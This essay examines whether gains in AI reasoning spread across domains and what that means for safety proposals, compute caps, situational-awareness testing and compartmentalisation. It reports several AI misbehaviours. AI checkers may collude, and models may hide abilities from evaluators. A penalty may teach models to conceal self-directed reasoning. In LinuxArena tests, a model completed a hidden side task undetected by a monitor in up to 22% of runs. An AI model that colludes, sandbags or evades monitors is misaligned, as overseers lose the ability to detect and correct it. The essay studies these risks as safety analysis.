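*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI systems. The first, o1, was a general reasoning model. OpenAI gave o1 extra reinforcement learning (RL) on programming to make the second, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary school students. Engineers also designed a strategy for o1-ioi by hand. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups to choose up to 50 submissions. The third, o3, had much more RL than o1 but no hand-designed strategy for the contest.

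The table shows their ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions.

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Only 134 of the 541 points that o1-ioi gained over o1 came from its specialised training. The rest came from choosing better among the programs it generated. On the IOI problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points under contest rules. A later version of o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360, with the same limit of 50 submissions and far fewer programs to choose from.

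During training, o3 learned a strategy that served some of the same purposes as the engineers' design. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program for the same problem and compared the two programs' answers. In this case, a general habit of checking one's work replaced a specialised technique.

The comparison does not show that generality itself made o3 better, because o3 also had more training. To test that, OpenAI would have had to give two copies of o1 as much training as o3 had, one on programming alone and the other across many subjects. OpenAI also didn't report how o1-ioi performed outside coding, so that model may have kept all of o1's other abilities.

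Developers also still specialise models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes how researchers first developed a more general competitive-programming system, then adapted the model and the method of using it for the 2026 contest. As with o1-ioi, the specialisation built on broader ability. A "medical model" or "coding model" built this way is named for its intended use, and the name may be a poor guide to what else it can do.

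Some systems are strong in only one domain. The best chess engines, for example, play far better than any person but can't reason about anything else. This is consistent with the argument by Sahoo and colleagues, which concerns language models that already know a great deal about the world. A developer who wants a narrow system may do better to build one from scratch than to narrow a general one, at least for tasks that don't need language or broad knowledge.

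### One factor behind many benchmarks

Benchmark scores also seem to support the view that models gain abilities together rather than separately. If models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, a single number for each model can account for most of the differences between them, as measured by the share of variance explained. Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 imply a large share. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7 between every pair, one common factor would explain (1 + 19 × 0.7) / 20, or about 72%, of the variance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single factor explained nearly 80% of the variance in a set of openly available models.

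Even a share of 100% would not show that the abilities are inseparable. As with the correlations, the reason may be that developers chose to improve many abilities at once, and they could choose to target fewer.

The share of variance that the common factor explains also depends on which models are in the sample. Including very weak models with very strong ones makes the factor look more important, because the weak models do badly at everything. Even if the factor explains 80% of the variance on a benchmark, the scores of equally capable models still differ, with a standard deviation √0.2, or about 45%, as large as that of the whole sample. When the sample ranges from tiny models to the largest, that leaves a lot of room for a model to be better at one ability than at others.

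In 2025, Epoch AI found a second factor in the remaining variation and named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. These models were relatively good at tasks that require acting over many steps and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Developers' training choices may have produced this profile, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

### Proposals that need some kind of separation

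Several proposals for safer AI depend on keeping some abilities or uses separate from others. If improving reasoning in one domain also improves it in others, whether each proposal could still work depends on what it needs to keep separate.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that together could do anything people wanted. Each system would carry out a bounded task with limited time and resources, such as designing chips, translating documents or developing new services. He proposed this as an alternative to one system that pursues its own goals.

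Drexler's proposal mainly requires separation by agency, meaning that the ability to solve problems is kept apart from the pursuit of long-term goals. Each service can know about other subjects. He points out that a translator can have broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. So a gain in reasoning that spread to every subject would not by itself defeat the proposal.

Non-separability would weaken a safeguard against AI systems colluding. Drexler argues that people can prevent collusion by having diverse systems check one another's work. If general models beat specialised ones, companies have a reason to run many services on the same weights. A checker with the same weights as the system it checks may miss the same errors, and may recognise its own style of reasoning in that system's work. Developers could still use models from different companies, but that would provide less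 diversity than Drexler had in mind.

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues rely even more heavily on separation by agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a *Scientist AI* that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use the system to do science, or to estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

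Such a system is useful because it can reason generally, so Bengio and colleagues would welcome gains that spread between sciences. But they also want the system to have no built-in situational awareness. If Sahoo and colleagues are right, a system good enough to explain chemistry and economics could also work out how companies train and test AI systems, and could apply that knowledge to itself once it had the relevant facts.

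That would not necessarily make it dangerous, because a system can know it is being tested without caring about the result. The proposal's safety depends more on whether training can produce accurate answers without producing a preference about what happens next. There is some reason to hope it can. OpenAI's model probably began to mention graders more often because thinking about them earned it reward, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to avoid training a system to please people. But someone could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most likely achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Preventing that requires controlling access to the system, whatever the system is like.

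In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues that autonomy, generality and intelligence are most dangerous in combination, and opposes building systems that are high in all three. He favours "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties. A self-driving car can be autonomous and capable but narrow, and a system that only answers questions can be general and capable but passive.

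Non-separability is a problem for the car in this scheme only if the developer builds it from a general language model, because a system trained from scratch to drive has little general reasoning to spread to other domains. The passive system is allowed broad abilities, so it depends instead on separating ability from agency, as the Scientist AI does. Aguirre also proposes hard limits on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI. These limits would work the same way whether or not reasoning can be improved in one domain without improving it in others.

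The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if developers build it soon, relies mostly on limits of that kind. Its 2025 draft of an international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Qwen3-14B-Base has 14.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations under the usual estimate of six per parameter for each token. The agreement would therefore have prohibited training a model that academic groups now use for routine experiments.

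A limit this strict does not require abilities to be separable. If anything, it makes most sense when they aren't, because a government that could reliably permit medical reasoning and prohibit the rest would have less need for a general cap. But the draft also allows exceptions for fields considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and those exceptions do require abilities to be separable by subject.

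An exception for a driving system trained on road data seems fairly safe in this respect. An exception for a large language model that reasons about medicine is much riskier, because the model might also become good at AI research. Even if all the training data was medical, inspectors would have to test the model in other domains before and after training, and be ready to withdraw the exception if scores rose in domains it was not meant to cover.

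### A safety test for every reasoning gain

Sahoo and colleagues propose a similar requirement for researchers, the *Reasoning Safety Parity Principle*, under which nobody should publish an improvement in reasoning without also measuring its effect on situational awareness. They compare this to clinical trials, which report a drug's side effects along with its benefits. Their Mirror Test would provide the measurements.

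The principle does not depend on non-separability being true, and measurement is most valuable if it is false. If every gain in reasoning were certain to raise situational awareness, developers could learn from a test only how large the increase was. But side effects vary widely between models and training methods, so developers could also use tests to find which ways of improving mathematical ability leave self-directed reasoning unchanged, and then prefer those.

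The tests would be cheap. Asking 2,000 questions before and after training, with 5,000 tokens per answer, takes 20 million tokens. At Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview output, $125 per million tokens, that costs $2,500. Testing small open models would cost far less. The controls would be more expensive, because a comparison with random rewards requires a second training run. A university group with one small model might reasonably skip the controls, but a company about to release a leading model has less justification for doing so.

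Developers already do part of this. Anthropic says in its safety report on Opus 5 that it found signs of evaluation awareness and used real codebases and working environments to make the results more trustworthy. But these results describe a nearly finished model, so they don't show which stage of training raised or lowered the awareness, as a before-and-after comparison would.

A harder problem is keeping the test valid. Sahoo and colleagues themselves argue that models learn from published benchmarks what evaluators look for, and that a strategically aware model would hide the abilities a test is meant to detect. Both objections apply to a standard Mirror Test. They reply that its questions must be indistinguishable from ordinary conversation, but that would be very difficult with a battery that every laboratory uses and every paper describes. Keeping the questions private and writing new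 ones for each test would help, but would make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

The comparison with medicine is also incomplete. A drug regulator can refuse a drug whose side effects are too severe, but nobody has established how large a rise in situational awareness is too large, or who would act on it. Some reported rises would also be due to chance. If 1,000 papers tested a training method that had no effect, using the usual two-sided 5% significance level, about 25 would still report a significant rise. Without a threshold and some replication, the rule could produce many measurements that nobody uses.

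A narrower version seems worthwhile. Journals could encourage the test, and governments or the companies themselves could require it for the most capable models and for large changes in reasoning training. That would focus testing where a hidden rise in strategic ability could do the most harm.

### Keeping reasoning in compartments

Sahoo and colleagues also call for research on *compartmentalisation*, which means keeping a model from reasoning about itself as far as possible. They suggest limiting the facts a model has about itself, penalising such reasoning during training, and filtering it as it occurs. They leave open whether any of these would work without making the model worse at reasoning about everything else.

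The penalty is the least promising option. The same paper warns elsewhere that training that penalises a model for expressing awareness may teach it to stay silent while it keeps the ability, and a penalty on a written chain of thought has this problem. The developer would see fewer remarks about tests and might conclude that the method had worked, even though it would have lost one of the few ways to detect a failure.

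Limiting the facts a model is given avoids that problem, but some of those facts are useful. A coding assistant needs to know whether it is working on a practice copy or on a live system that customers depend on, because it may take risks with the live system if it wrongly believes it is in a test. A model that advises doctors has to know something about its own limits to warn them when it is likely to be wrong. So a developer would have to decide which kinds of self-knowledge to withhold, such as details of particular safety tests, and accept that a strong reasoner might work out some of what was withheld.

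Even so, a modest research effort seems worthwhile. If it succeeded in a single model, it would give developers a choice they don't have now. If careful attempts kept failing, that would be better evidence for non-separability than the formal argument.

### When the useful gains spread too

If harmful gains spread because reasoning is general, helpful ones should spread for the same reason. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, giving people a chance to repair them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. A developer who had kept security skills out of the model would also have kept it from finding these flaws.

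Training a model in mathematics might also make it better at safety research, such as finding the gap in an argument that an AI system is safe, or noticing that another model's explanation doesn't match what that model did. Nobody has shown that mathematics training has these effects, and they deserve the same scepticism as the predicted rise in situational awareness. But both predictions rest on the same general argument, so anyone who accepts it for situational awareness has to accept it for safety research too.

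Developers would give up more by holding back a dangerous ability if it can't be isolated, because slowing dangerous reasoning would also slow medicine, software repair and work on safety. Some people will see that as a reason to continue, and others as a reason to stop all development until safety research catches up. Non-separability doesn't determine who is right, because that depends on how likely and how severe the harms are.

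Gains that spread to both attackers and defenders do not necessarily cancel out. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to find and patch them all, and many organisations install patches late. Developers can try to offset the attacker's advantage by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's tests of AI monitors show how uneven the result can be when both the monitor and the model it watches improve. In LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. With prompts chosen to bring out its best performance, Mythos Preview succeeded about 15% of the time against a monitor based on Opus 4.6. Anthropic later tested Mythos 5.1 against a stronger monitor, Opus 4.8, and reports that the model succeeded 13.9% of the time when it reasoned before acting and 22% of the time when it did not. Whether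 the new monitor did better or worse than the old one therefore depended on whether the model reasoned first.
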